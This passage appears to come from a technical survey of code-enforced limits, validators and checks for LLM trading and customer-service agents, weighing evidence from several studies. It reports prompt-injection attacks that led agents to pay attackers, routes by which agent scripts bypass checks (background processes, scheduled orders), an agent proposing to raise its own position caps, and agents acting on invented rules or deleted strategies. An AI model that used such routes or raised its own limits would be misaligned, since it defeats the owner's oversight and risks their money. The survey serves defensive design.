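### Accounts that lost money within their limits

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models of the time $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a US prediction market, from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and its positions, and could search the web before deciding what to trade. Code outside the models capped the amount paid for positions in any one market at 15% of the account's value. It also refused any order the account could not pay for, and the models could not borrow.

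All six accounts lost money, with returns from −16.0% for GLM-4.7 to −30.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The largest loss on a single market was $927.64, below the roughly $1,500 the cap allowed.

A cap on each market does not limit how many markets a model bets on, so seven positions of 14% each would commit 98% of the account. Positions in different markets can also lose money together. Depending on the model, 71% to 97% of settled positions were bets on the weather, where one bad forecast can affect several contracts. On February 11, Grok 4.20 lost several related bets in a little over five hours, and its account fell 9%, from $10,196 to $9,279.

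Zhang and colleagues do not describe a drawdown halt. A 10% halt like the one in the example account would have triggered in all six accounts, because their largest drawdowns ranged from 16.3% to 30.9%. Grok 4.20's account peaked at $11,555 on February 6 and was already about 12% below that when the February 11 losses began. By then, a halt would have blocked new positions but left existing ones open.

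The experiment cannot show how much the cap helped, because no model traded without it and the paper does not report how many orders the cap blocked. An uncapped model might have staked everything on one wrong forecast, or it might never have put more than 15% in one market.

The same cap applied on Polymarket, another prediction market, where the six models could trade real money from February 9. They lost an average of 1.1% there in four weeks, and that average includes one model that never traded. On Kalshi, the accounts lost between about 5% and 20% after February 14. Something other than the cap must explain the difference. It may be the choice of markets, since the models could search all of Polymarket but had a fixed list on Kalshi.

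A much larger trial had a similar result. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day trial in which 3,505 owners funded agents with the cryptocurrency ether. The agents traded 12 memecoins, tokens with little purpose beyond speculation. Code enforced each owner's maximum trade size, a limit on how far the price could slip, a balance check and a list of permitted tokens.

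Of the transactions the system submitted, 99.9% went through. This figure excludes malformed orders and those the checks rejected, so it measures how reliably the system executed valid orders, not how many bad orders the checks caught.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, a later paper by the same group, reports that the median account ended with about 49% of its value and that 16.2% of accounts made a profit. Owners as a group still withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited, so larger accounts must have done better or kept more of their money out of the market.

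A limit on the size of each trade cannot prevent losses from frequent trading. Each swap in this market cost 2.3% in fees, so 30 swaps of the whole balance would halve an account even if prices never moved. Owners could set the maximum trade size as high as 100%, which would allow all of those swaps.

### Risk advice in the prompt

Wang and colleagues, who built Raven-Agent, cite Prediction Arena as evidence that only limits in code held and that models frequently ignored risk advice in their prompts. The Prediction Arena paper does not support the claim about advice. Its prompts advised the models on position sizes and encouraged them to trade only when they expected a profit, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the models followed this advice.

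Losses alone don't show whether a model followed the advice on bet sizes, because it can follow that advice and still lose money on poor forecasts. GPT-5.2's largest loss on a settled market was $124, or about 1% of its starting money. It seems to have kept its bets small, though the advice may not have been the reason.

The tests that Barton and colleagues ran before their launch provide better evidence. One sentence in the prompt told agents that every trade cost 2.3% in fees. Agents mentioned fees in 3% of their written reasoning when that sentence was in the eighth paragraph, and in 74% when the researchers moved it to the first. A warning's effect can therefore depend heavily on where it appears in the prompt.

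A maximum in a prompt can also become a target. Agents told to "allocate up to 33%" treated 33% as the right amount, and some kept trading to get back to it. A maximum in code does not have this effect unless the figure appears in the model's input, for example in an error message.

Owners may also mistake a setting that only changes the prompt for an enforced limit. DX Terminal Pro had a "Trade Size" slider that guided how much the model chose to spend, while code enforced a separate maximum. In the group's later system, a slider for trading frequency had so little effect that agents often traded far more than its setting when the owner's written strategy called for it.

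That later system traded crypto futures with leverage, mostly in simulated accounts. An exchange *liquidates*, or forcibly closes, a leveraged position when losses have nearly used up the money behind it. The researchers tried requiring the models to calculate how far the price could move before this happened. The models stated the distance for 45% of the positions they opened, but chose the same sizes. Positions with a stated distance were liquidated more often than those without one (5.8% against 1.2%).

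Calculating the distance to liquidation probably did not cause those liquidations. The researchers did not assign the calculation at random, and they think models stated the distance more often when they were trading aggressively. Leverage mostly followed a risk setting chosen by the owner, and median leverage was 5 in both calm and volatile markets. Asking the model to think about liquidation could do little if the owner's setting largely determined the leverage. The paper recommends a cap in code that falls as volatility rises, which would limit leverage directly, but the researchers have not tested one.

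### Fixed rules for exits and bet sizes

The same paper has some evidence that a fixed rule can reduce trading losses. The researchers compared the results of 6,400 closed positions with what an exit rule would have produced. The rule closes a position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain, whatever the model predicts.

The rule improved the result by an average of 0.39% per position, with an uncertainty range of 0.21% to 0.57%. About 60% of the gain came from the 205 positions that had ended in liquidation, so the rule helped mainly by cutting off the largest losses. Even with the best of the 16 exit rules tested, the agents lost an average of about 0.1% per position. The simulated accounts traded at the quoted price, while a real stop-loss often fills at a worse one, so the benefit could be smaller in practice.

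Wang and colleagues tested a wider set of rules on forecasts that Raven-Agent had made while trading real money on Polymarket. They calculated what five betting methods would have earned using the same forecasts and prices.

| Betting method | Trades | Money staked | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every contract that the forecast considered underpriced | 58 | $580 | −10.7% |
| The same trades, with larger stakes where the forecast was further above the price | 58 | $580 | −55.5% |
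| $10, but only where the gap was more than 5 percentage points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% |
| $10 on trades that passed Raven-Agent's checks | 42 | $420 | −4.7% |
| The same 42 trades, with stakes from Raven-Agent's formula | 42 | $820 | +15.9% |

The second method did so badly because it staked the most money on the forecasts furthest from the market price, and those were often wrong. A large stake can therefore be a sign of a bad forecast as well as a promising one.

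Staking $10 on each of the 58 trades would have lost 10.7% overall, while staking $10 on each of the 42 that passed the checks would have lost 4.7%. The 16 trades that the checks removed would have lost $42 on $160 staked. With so few trades, the difference could easily be chance.

Even if the improvement is real, limits may not have produced it. Raven-Agent's code rejects a trade if the market data is old, the model's confidence is low, too few contracts are on offer, or the account already has too much at stake on the same event. Only the last check limits exposure, while the others determine which forecasts the agent acts on. The replay also held every position until the event was decided or the evaluation ended, so it never tested Raven-Agent's stop-loss.

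The jump from −4.7% to +15.9% came from the different stakes, since the trades were the same. The formula is the quarter-Kelly rule described earlier, with caps on its output. No method used it on all 58 trades, so the replay cannot show whether the formula would have worked without the checks.

The researchers give a 95% range of 3.8% to 30.0% for the full system's return. Their method treats the 42 trades as independent, but bets on related events can win or lose together, which would make the true range wider. When they added 90 trades from an earlier version of the agent, with $10 on each of the 132 trades, the return was 5.9% and the range included zero. The earlier version had already selected all 90 of those trades, so they don't show how unfiltered trading would have performed.

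### Checks that rejected nothing

AllPath, the personal trading agent with a simulated account, has an order gate that caps order values and separate integrity gates that check the agent's changes to its own strategy files. Most of the published results concern the integrity gates, which do not check amounts.

Zhang and Li cover August 11 to October 2, 2026. For the first two and a half weeks, every revision from the agent's nightly review needed the operator's approval. The operator approved four and rejected two, both of which had passed the integrity gates. After prices rose, the agent had proposed buying near the new price instead of waiting for a fall. The operator expected chip stocks to fall back and preferred to wait.

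A fixed rule could not have settled that disagreement, but code could have caught that one of the two revisions also raised the strategy's caps on position size. Only the operator can change AllPath's account-wide caps, but the agent can propose changes to the position caps inside a strategy. A rule that sends every proposed increase in these caps to the operator would be simple to add.

From the evening of August 27, revisions from the nightly review took effect without approval, usually within two minutes. The integrity gates rejected none of these 56 revisions, but this is weak evidence that the agent never makes a faulty one. The code also checks each proposal when the agent submits it, which may stop some faults before they reach the final gates. With no rejections in 56 attempts, the true rejection rate could still be as high as about 5%.

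The operator did not always want the changes that passed the gates. The agent added 19 rules during this period, and the operator removed 11 of them after a median of eight days. Four of the 11 came from a single decision by the agent to add an exit rule for options to four strategies on the same night. Zhang and Li caution that a removal does not prove a rule was wrong, since the operator may have been reorganising the strategy. The operator still reviewed the agent's rules, but now did so after they had been live for about a week.

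There is much less evidence about the order gate. Twelve stock orders went to the operator, who approved 11. Other orders came from rules that the operator had authorised in advance, so only the code checked them. The paper does not report how many of these the value cap blocked, or the account's return. The operator is also one of the paper's two authors, and a different person might have accepted or removed different rules.

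### When checks help an agent finish its task

Customer service offers clearer comparisons because researchers can run the same task many times with and without a check. In the *τ²-bench* test, an agent serves a simulated customer and must follow a company's written policy. The booking tools in its airline tasks carry out any correctly formatted request, even one the policy forbids, so a wrongly cancelled booking produces no error message. The trading equivalent is a broker that accepts an order for 2,000 shares as readily as one for 20.

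Reddy and colleagues put four checks in front of these tools. The checks block cancellations that the fare rules do not allow, incorrect baggage changes, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent has not yet read. Each check compares the proposed action with the booking database.

| Model | Runs in each condition | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
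| GPT-4o mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, repeated | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The repeat makes it unlikely that the improvement in GPT-4o mini, an older, inexpensive model, was due to chance. But the repeat used the same 50 tasks, and the researchers had written the checks for the airline policy that those tasks test, so the gain could be smaller on new tasks. The GPT-5.2 result was not repeated and is much less certain, with a range of 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

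For GPT-4o mini, most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a check blocked something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance.

The researchers compared each blocked action with the correct solution to the task and found that the checks differed greatly in *precision*, the share of blocked actions that were wrong. The cancellation check blocked 161 actions, all of them wrong, for a precision of 100%. The baggage check blocked 42 actions, of which only 2 were wrong, for a precision of 5%. A trading rule with that record would reject 20 good orders for every bad one. The overall success rate did not reveal this fault, because it rose anyway.

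Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation check with almost all of the improvement. It was the only check whose removal lowered success, but the drop was small, so the check's share of the gain is less certain than its precision. The check helped most clearly in a task where the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the check handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without it succeeded at most once in 16. The false information cannot affect the check because it reads the booking record.

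A correct rejection did not always lead to a completed task. In one task, GPT-4o mini repeatedly triggered the same check, never found a permitted solution, and failed all five attempts. The researchers did not test whether a more forceful prompt would have produced part of the gain. Each rejection also came with a reason, which may have helped the agent independently of the block.

### When checks cost more than they gain

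In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) applied a larger set of rules to the same benchmark and found no such gain. They tested five very small to medium-sized Qwen models on 278 tasks in retail, airline and telecom service. They wrote 45 rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved that the program's decisions match the rules. The proof does not show that the rules capture all of the company's policy or that the input data is correct.

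Each model attempted every task three times: once without LeanGuard, once with LeanGuard rejecting forbidden actions without explanation, and once with LeanGuard also giving the reason and a hint.

| Result | No checks | Rejection only | Rejection with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which an AI judge found a policy violation | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
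| Forbidden actions carried out | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros show that the limit held, as it must if every action passes through the program. The fall in completed tasks from 72.7% to 68.9% is too large to be due to chance, but the smaller fall to 70.9% could be. With rejection only, nearly all of the loss came from retail tasks, where completion fell from 73.9% to 65.3%. One retail rule allowed only one modification to an order, which was stricter than the benchmark's own policy and may explain part of the retail loss.

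The judge's figures are approximate. The judge was the largest of the five Qwen models, so it also graded its own runs. Sankar and colleagues examined the 88 runs it had flagged despite LeanGuard's rejections and explanations. In some, the judge did not account for facts available to the program, such as a record that the customer's phone was abroad. Others involved requirements that the rules did not cover. A few flags resulted from faulty records of the customer's consent.

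The checks of Reddy and colleagues probably helped more mainly because their agent made more of the errors that a check can prevent. With GPT-4o mini, a check blocked something in 83 of 250 runs, or 33%. Without LeanGuard, the Qwen models carried out a forbidden action in only 28 of 1,390 runs, or 2%, though this is a minimum because the researchers could not check the customer's consent afterward. LeanGuard had little damage to prevent, but it still interrupted many runs, stopping 1,702 actions across the two sets of guarded runs. Almost a third of these were harmless attempts by the agent to use tools that only the customer had.

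Agents recovered more often when told why an action was blocked, but recovery was still rare. They later met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of blocked actions when given a reason, compared with 5.5% when given only a rejection.

Sankar and colleagues also tested whether software could correct rejected actions on its own. They reran 252 rejections caused by a wrong value, and the software found a permitted alternative for 88. In 64 of these, it redirected a refund to the original payment method. Such a repair works best when the rules leave only one sensible value, but a cap on order size leaves many.

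LeanGuard's test on *DTap*, a benchmark in which attackers try to make agents do harm, is an extreme case. In the finance tasks, the researchers gave the agents permission to read data but not to trade. The success rate of attacks through direct instructions fell from 35.6% to 0%, but the completion rate for legitimate tasks also fell, from 86.7% to 0%. LeanGuard also stopped 835 market orders for stocks because they had no price, so it could not determine their cost. A validator that fetches a current quote can check such orders.

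### Limits that hold and results that improve

The table separates the two kinds of evidence.

| System | Did the limit hold? | Did the same agents run without it? | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction Arena | No reported breach | No | Unknown; all six accounts lost money |
| DX Terminal Pro | No reported breach | No | Unknown; the median account lost half its value |
| Raven-Agent | Part of the calculation | Yes, but filters and stakes changed too | Better, but the cause is unclear |
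| AllPath | No count for the order gate | No | Unknown; no returns reported |
| Airline checks | Blocked actions did not run | Yes | 12 points more success for GPT-4o mini, 10 for GPT-5.2 |
| LeanGuard | No forbidden action ran | Yes | Fewer flagged runs, but 2 to 4 points fewer tasks completed |

Returns would be a poor measure of how well a size limit works, even in a trial with a proper comparison. The six Kalshi accounts made 2,916 trades. If one order in 1,000 contained an extreme error, the experiment would have included about three such errors, and losses from ordinary bad forecasts could easily hide their effect.

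An owner can learn more by letting the validator record its verdicts on a simulated account without blocking anything. The record shows how many wrong orders the validator would have stopped and how many correct ones it would have blocked, and the owner can work out what each would have cost. Sankar and colleagues did this when they applied their rules to the runs without LeanGuard and found the 33 forbidden actions. Someone has to judge whether each flagged order was really wrong. A clean record also has limited value, because 1,000 orders without an extreme error are still consistent with an error rate of about one in 330. In the example account, a single such error could be the $300,000 order.

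## Errors that pass every check

A validator reads only the proposed parameters and the account state, with no access to what the owner wanted or to the truth about the market. Suppose the owner of the example account asks for 20 shares of XYZ at $150, and the agent writes an order for 20. On another day, with the same balance, positions and prices, the owner asks for 2 shares and the agent again writes 20. Both orders cost $3,000 and look identical to the validator, so it gives them the same verdict. It must therefore either accept the tenfold error or reject the correct order.

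This holds for any set of rules. A validator is a function *v*(*a*, *s*) of the proposed action *a* and the account state *s*, and it returns one result for each pair of inputs. The two orders have the same *a* and *s*, so adding rules can only change the verdict they share. The same is true of any other check that reads only *a* and *s*. To separate the orders, a check needs another input that differs between them, such as the quantity in the owner's request.

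Without that input, the owner can only choose whichever mistake costs less. If 1,000 orders look alike and one is wrong, accepting them all misses one error, while rejecting them all blocks 999 correct orders. Rejecting them is better only if a missed error costs more than 999 times as much as a false rejection. That is unlikely for a $3,000 stock order, because the owner can usually sell the 18 unwanted shares at a small loss. It is more plausible for an irreversible transfer.

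In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) encountered both kinds of mistake when they tested fixed rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that agents read. In the banking tasks, one rule let the agent pay only people whom the user had named or who already appeared in the transaction history. The rules blocked every payment to the attacker's account. But in 11 of 140 tests with Llama-3.3-70B, the agent followed a hidden instruction and paid someone in the history. These payments totaled $41,250. A payment that the user had requested could have looked the same.

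A stricter rule for workplace chat let the agent write only to channels, users and web addresses that the user had named. With a different model, no attack succeeded, but the agent's completion rate for legitimate tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Many of those tasks require the agent to act on names it finds by reading, and it finds the attacker's names the same way.

The table lists eight kinds of error that can pass the example account's checks. In each case, the order is under the $10,000 cap and the exposure the validator calculates is under its limit.

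| Error | Example | Information that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible but wrong size | The owner asks for 2 shares and the agent orders 20 | The quantity in the owner's request |
| Buy instead of sell | The owner wants to sell 20 shares and the agent buys 20 more | The side in the owner's request |
| Wrong security | The agent buys a company with a similar name | The ticker that the owner chose |
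| Sound order based on a false belief | The agent buys after misreading a loss as a profit | The company's original announcement |
| Omitted action | The agent buys 20 shares but never places the stop-loss that the owner requires | A list of the actions that each position needs |
| False balance or price | The account holds $48,000 of shares, but the validator's record shows $30,000 | The broker's own record |
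| Faulty or outdated rule | Someone typed the exposure cap as $500,000 | Test orders with known correct verdicts |
| Action outside the validator's reach | A script sends an order straight to the broker | The broker's list of orders, compared with the validator's log |

### Orders that differ from the request

Small arithmetic errors, such as the 1% slip described earlier, are the mildest size errors. Confusing buy and sell does more damage, because the resulting position is wrong by twice the size of the order. If the account holds 20 shares and the owner wants to sell them all, a mistaken purchase of 20 leaves it with 40 instead of none.

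The opposite mistake is easier to catch. If the owner wants to buy a stock that the account does not hold, a rule against short selling would block a mistaken sale.

A price check can sometimes catch a wrong ticker. If the model looks up XYZ at $150 but writes the ticker of a company that trades at $40, the order's limit price will be far from the market quote and the validator will reject it. But if the model looks up the wrong company, the price and ticker will match, and the order will pass the check.

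A list of permitted securities limits what an agent can trade. Raven-Agent, the prediction-market agent that Wang and colleagues built, rejects any contract outside such a list. The trading company Hygentra had declared a set of 12 assets for four of its own agents, but Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, found that 165 of the agents' 2,627 positions were in two cryptocurrencies outside that set. An enforced list would have blocked those orders. The count alone does not establish whether the agents chose the wrong assets or someone had forgotten to update the list. Even an enforced list would not stop an agent from choosing the wrong stock among those permitted.

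Comparing the order with the owner's request would catch all three errors, but only if code can read the request reliably. Yu and colleagues tried a simple version. For most actions other than payments, their rule counted a change as requested if the user's messages contained a verb such as "update" or "pay", or pointed the agent to a document to act on. In one test, the user had asked the agent to send an email, so the rule allowed a calendar event that an attacker had ordered.

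Checking an action against the details of a request can also go wrong. In another test, the rules blocked the deletion of file 11, which the user had asked for. The agent deleted file 1 instead. The rules allowed this because the number 1 appeared in the request, although only as a list item's number.

A form avoids this problem. The owner selects "buy", picks XYZ and enters $3,000, and the form sends these values to the validator without going through the model. The validator can then require the model's order to have the same side and ticker, and a total within a few dollars of $3,000.

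Comparing an order with the owner's request works only if there is a request, and many agents choose trades themselves. The owner can still give standing instructions, such as which stocks to buy and how much of each to hold, but any trade within those instructions will pass. A person who reviews the trade can apply a preference that no rule records, as AllPath's operator did when rejecting two strategy changes that had passed the integrity gates.

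### Sound orders based on false beliefs

An agent's intention can also rest on a mistake, even when the order matches it perfectly. Barton and colleagues saw this while testing DX Terminal Pro, their market for trading agents, before its launch. In 57% of decisions to sell, the agents' written reasoning cited trading rules that did not exist, such as "Rule A". The rate fell to 3% after the developers removed legal-sounding wording from the prompt and told the agents that their earlier decisions were not precedents.

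Another misunderstanding led to 4,938 sell orders in three hours. The market periodically eliminated its least valuable token and compensated the holders from a reserve. When one token's price crashed during an elimination, agents sold it, even though keeping it for the compensation could have been better. Selling tokens from an account's own holdings at the current price breaks no limit. The developers fixed the problem by explaining the payout in the prompt before mentioning the crash.

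Orders based on outdated instructions can also pass every check. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* describes an agent that opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and was still citing the deleted text three weeks later. A validator could require each order to carry the current strategy's version number. This would catch an agent that repeats an old number, but not one that attaches the new number to reasoning based on the old strategy.

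Code can check an agent's belief only if the agent states it in a testable form. If the reason for an order is "the price is below $205", the validator can compare that figure with a quote, but it can't test "the company's prospects have improved" this way. Even a true reason doesn't guarantee a good decision, because the agent's stated reason may differ from what actually produced the order. Barton and colleagues' figure of 57% has the same limitation, because it measures what the agents wrote.

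Options leave more room for this kind of error because a trader can be right about a stock's direction and still lose money. In an example from Wang and Saxena, an agent buys a 30-day call (an option to buy a stock at a fixed price) just before a scheduled announcement, when the option's price implies volatility of 80%. If implied volatility then drops to 25%, the option loses money unless the stock rises by more than 8.7%.

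Comparing the order with the market price would not catch this error, because the agent pays the market price. A check would need an independent estimate of how far volatility is likely to fall after the announcement. That estimate is a forecast, so the check could also be wrong.

### Missing actions

A validator that runs only when an order arrives can miss an absent stop-loss, because it never runs for an order the agent fails to send. If the agent sells a put but leaves out the second put that protects it, the omission is easier to catch, since the validator can calculate the largest possible loss on the order it does receive.

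Even an order that includes a stop-loss level may end up unprotected. All 2,627 positions that Naja and colleagues studied had a stop-loss level on record. But from August 13 to 25, 2026, a configuration change during a move to new infrastructure prevented Hygentra's software from executing stop-losses or profit targets. Every order would still have passed a check that the stop-loss field was filled in.

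The trading results also would not have revealed that the stop-losses were off. The outage affected 30 trades, which happened to improve the results of two agents. Without those trades, the sum of one agent's percentage returns drops from +9.9 to −4.7 points.

A check that runs every minute can find the problem by raising an alarm if the price has passed a position's stop but the position is still open. If the broker holds the stop-loss as a separate order, the check can also confirm that this order exists and covers all the shares, which reveals a missing stop before the price reaches the stop level. The check must run separately from the software that executes the stops, because a single configuration change could otherwise disable both.

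A timer also helps when an order becomes unsuitable after the validator has accepted it. Suppose the agent places an order to buy a company's shares at $150, and the company then announces bad news. The agent should cancel the order, but if it does nothing, the validator has no new order to check.

### False balances and prices

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) found that false account data turned one agent's 0.91% gain into a 61.02% loss, with position use at 646.86% of capital. The example account's exposure cap, half of its starting value, would block new purchases long before positions grew that large, but only if the validator had the true positions. A validator that used the same false record as the agent could keep accepting orders.

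An independent source of data can catch some of these errors. The validator can keep its own total from completed orders and regularly compare it with the broker's record. For prices, it can compare two feeds and refuse new purchases if they differ by more than, say, 1%. A disagreement means at least one source is wrong, but someone still has to find out which. Raven-Agent checks only the age of a quote, which stops old prices but not new prices that are wrong.

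These comparisons appear to be rare. None of the 26 options-trading systems that Wang and Saxena examined cross-checks its market data or authenticates the sources of the text it reads. Limits enforced outside the model are more common, so developers have paid more attention to order sizes than to the data behind them.

A second feed helps less if its errors are not independent of the first feed's. Suppose each feed gives a wrong price for one order in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both feeds are wrong together for about one order in a million, and even then their prices would usually differ. But if half of each feed's errors come from a supplier that both use, the two give the same wrong price for about one order in 2,000, so the second feed only halves the number of missed errors.

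The same applies to text. Ten news sites that repeat one false report count as one source, so an agent that trades on a takeover announcement should look for it in the company's own filing.

### Faulty and outdated rules

Some errors pass because the rule meant to stop them is defective. Yu and colleagues measured how often a language model writes defective rules. They had a medium-sized open model read the airline and retail policies from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and propose rules for an agent's tools. Code then checked whether each rule could work and found structural defects in 29 of 79 proposed airline rules and 7 of 53 retail rules. Many proposals were repeated attempts at the same rule, because the model read each policy five times.

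Checks written in code repaired or discarded the defective rules. When the researchers turned these checks off in a separate run, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work. The table shows several of the faults from their tests, each with an equivalent for a trading validator.

| Fault | What happened | Trading equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A rule blocks the step needed to satisfy it | Customers had to identify themselves before the agent could use any tool, including the tools that identify customers | The agent needs a current quote before it can contact the broker, even to ask for a quote |
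| A rule reads a field that the action lacks | A rule that checked `recipient` applied to an email tool whose field is `recipients`, so it never blocked anything | A cap on `quantity` applies to orders that state only a dollar amount |
| A condition is reversed | The agent could not request payment while a bill was overdue, which is when it should | The agent can sell only shares that the account does not own |
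| A rule is missing | No rule specified which card could receive a refund | No rule covers short sales |

A rule that never blocks anything is more dangerous than one that blocks every action, because the system seems normal instead of visibly failing when the agent stops working. In the workplace-chat tests, all 15 attacks that succeeded under one set of rules got past a rule that needed a field its tool didn't have.

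Missing data can disable a sound rule in the same way. Suppose the owner bans trading in certain stocks, and the file that lists them fails to load. The rule then blocks nothing. If the rule instead permitted only stocks on an approved list, it would block every trade if that list failed to load. Yu and colleagues prefer this second form for rules about confirmation and authorisation because it fails closed.

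The reversed condition passed all the structural checks. The researchers caught it by replaying the rule on recordings of an agent that had worked without any rules. In successful runs, the agent had requested a payment 49 times, and the rule would have blocked 47 of those requests. An owner can do the same with past orders that turned out to be correct. This replay finds only rules that block too much, so the owner still needs test orders that the validator should reject.

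The rules that passed the checks reduced the share of record-changing actions that broke the encoded policy from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. More than half of the remaining retail violations involved two parts of the policy for which the model had produced no rule.

Writing the rules twice can expose mistakes, but only if the two versions do not share them. Yu and colleagues compared the model's airline rules with a set written by hand. The model's rules blocked 228 actions in recorded runs, and the handwritten rules blocked all of them too. At least four of those actions should have been allowed. The policy lets passengers with the cheapest tickets upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights, but neither set of rules allowed this. The researchers found the mistake only after they had another model review the blocked actions against the full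 policy and then checked its answers against the records.

A correct rule can also become outdated. If the owner of the example account withdraws $50,000, the unchanged exposure cap allows the agent to invest everything that remains. The code still enforces the old cap and passes every test based on it. Asking the owner to confirm the limits after any large deposit or withdrawal would catch this.

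### Actions that never reach the validator

A validator cannot stop an order that reaches the broker by another route. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) identifies 15 routes by which an agent's software can act and compares eight arrangements of checks, including one with no checks. Five of the routes avoid every check except one in the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls files, network connections and other programs. For example, an agent can start a background process that continues after its tool call ends, or schedule a script to run later. In a trading system, that script could place orders overnight.

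The researchers also ran a fixed set of 15 actions against real products. In one arrangement, checks in the program that runs the agent and at a gateway to its tools together covered all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included opening network connections, writing files and reading credentials, took effect unchecked. No model chose the actions, so the test shows which routes were open, not how often an agent would use them. The actions covered only four of the 15 routes, and the results for the rest come from analysing the designs.

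A product that works in the kernel checked seven of the eight actions that the other arrangement missed, but none of the seven tool calls, so using both would have covered 14 of the 15 actions. The kernel check still could not replace a trading validator, because it inspects the file or network address a program uses, not the contents of an order. It could block a connection to the broker, but it could not block an order for 2,000 shares while allowing one for 20.

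Toyoda and colleagues also stress that checking an action does not guarantee that it was judged correctly. Sending every order through the validator prevents orders from bypassing it, but the validator can still accept an order for the wrong stock.

For a trading agent, the most important step is to keep the broker credentials out of reach of both the model and any script it can start. The owner can also block the agent's computer from connecting to the broker. When Toyoda and colleagues blocked direct network connections, both test actions that tried to open one failed.

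In case these barriers fail, the timed program that looks for missing stop-losses can also look for orders that bypassed the validator:

```
every minute:
    for each position at the broker:
        alarm if a required stop is missing
        alarm if the price has passed the stop
    for each new order at the broker:
        alarm if the validator's log has no matching approval
```

This finds an unchecked order only after the broker has received it, which may be too late to cancel. It can still prevent another if the alarm also revokes the agent's credentials. The program should get its list of orders directly from the broker, because an agent that bypassed the validator might also leave the order out of its own records.

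### Whether models drift towards their limits

If a model has learned that orders up to $10,000 will pass, it may place larger orders than it otherwise would. These would be hard for the validator to catch, because an order for $9,900 is within the cap even if $3,000 would have been sensible.

Some evidence suggests that models treat stated numbers as targets. Besides the agents that treated "up to 33%" as an instruction to hold 33%, Barton and colleagues saw this with a setting for trading activity. For each activity level, their prompt gave a minimum share of turns in which the agent should watch the market without trading. Agents at the highest level traded in 8.3% of turns, compared with 10.7% at the middle level. After the developers replaced the numbers with comparative wording, trading again rose with the activity level, as expected.

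In the same group's later system, the agents' leverage also largely tracked any leverage figure that owners mentioned in their strategy, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean that the two always rise together). But an owner who mentions a figure may want the agent to use it, so this is weaker evidence about limits. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reports that higher numbers in a prompt generally raised the estimates of six small, older models, but the effect varied widely in size and sometimes reversed.

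None of this shows a gradual drift. Naja and colleagues looked for a related change, in which agents take more risk after losing money, and did not find it. The agents set their stop-losses no further away after one or two losses than after a win. They also kept to a limit of five open positions in 23 of 24 runs. The agents belonged to the researchers' own company, and people had configured their risk rules, so other agents may behave differently.

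None of these studies varied a cap enforced by code to see whether order sizes changed with it. An owner could test this on a simulated account by running the same agent with caps of $5,000, $10,000 and $20,000 stated in the prompt, and then with no cap stated. If orders grow with the stated cap, the owner can leave the figure out of both the prompt and the error messages.

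## Learned classifiers compared with fixed rules

Many errors that pass fixed checks would look odd to someone who knew the owner's habits or had read the request. Learned checks are meant to use that knowledge. Developers use three main kinds of learned check.

A *statistical classifier* takes several numbers that describe an order or a trading session, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up. It raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. The weights are learned from examples that someone has labelled as good or bad, which is difficult when wrong orders are rare.

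An *outlier detector* needs only past orders. It estimates which values are usual and flags very unlikely ones. Suppose the agent in the example account typically places orders of about $1,500, and most are within a factor of 1.8 of that. A detector that allows the cube of this factor (about 5.8) in either direction accepts orders between about $260 and $8,700. It flags the $300,000 order, as the $10,000 cap does, and also a $30 order caused by a shifted decimal, which no maximum can catch. With more inputs, the detector could learn that the agent rarely spends more than $500 on one stock and flag a $3,000 order for it.

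An AI judge doesn't need past orders. It can also read the owner's request, so it can distinguish between two orders that look identical to a validator.

A classifier with frozen weights is as repeatable as a validator, since the same inputs always give the same total. But the validator's owner can explain why its cap is $10,000, while the detector's $8,700 limit comes from past orders and would change if someone refitted it to newer ones. Anyone can print the formula for a classifier with seven inputs, but the formula does little to explain why one order fails and a similar one passes.

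An AI judge has no written boundary, and its verdicts may change even if its weights are frozen. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, ran one judge with randomness turned off. On four types of error, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty cases. With the same prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model, it flagged between 20% and 26%.

### Claude as a market maker

Nandi and colleagues compared fixed and learned checks in TradeGauntlet, their simulated market. They distinguish a *gate*, such as a validator, which can reject an order before it reaches the market, from a *detector*, which scans orders afterwards and raises alerts.

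Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 traded in 1,680 sessions of 12 minutes each. Once a minute, the model received current prices, its open orders, its trades and the reason for any rejection, and replied with new orders. In half the sessions, it had to buy 40 lots cheaply. In the others, it had to make a market without holding or owing more than 30 lots. Some prompts added a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

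Fixed conduct rules then checked the orders for four patterns, three of which resemble market manipulation. The fourth is a *self-match*, in which a trader's new order trades with an earlier order from the same trader. Every alert in the study was a self-match during market making.

| Model and prompt | Self-match, no gate | Self-match, strictest gate | Lots traded both ways, no gate | Lots traded both ways, strictest gate |
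|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5, task only | 10 of 30 sessions | 0 of 30 | 22.9 | 18.1 |
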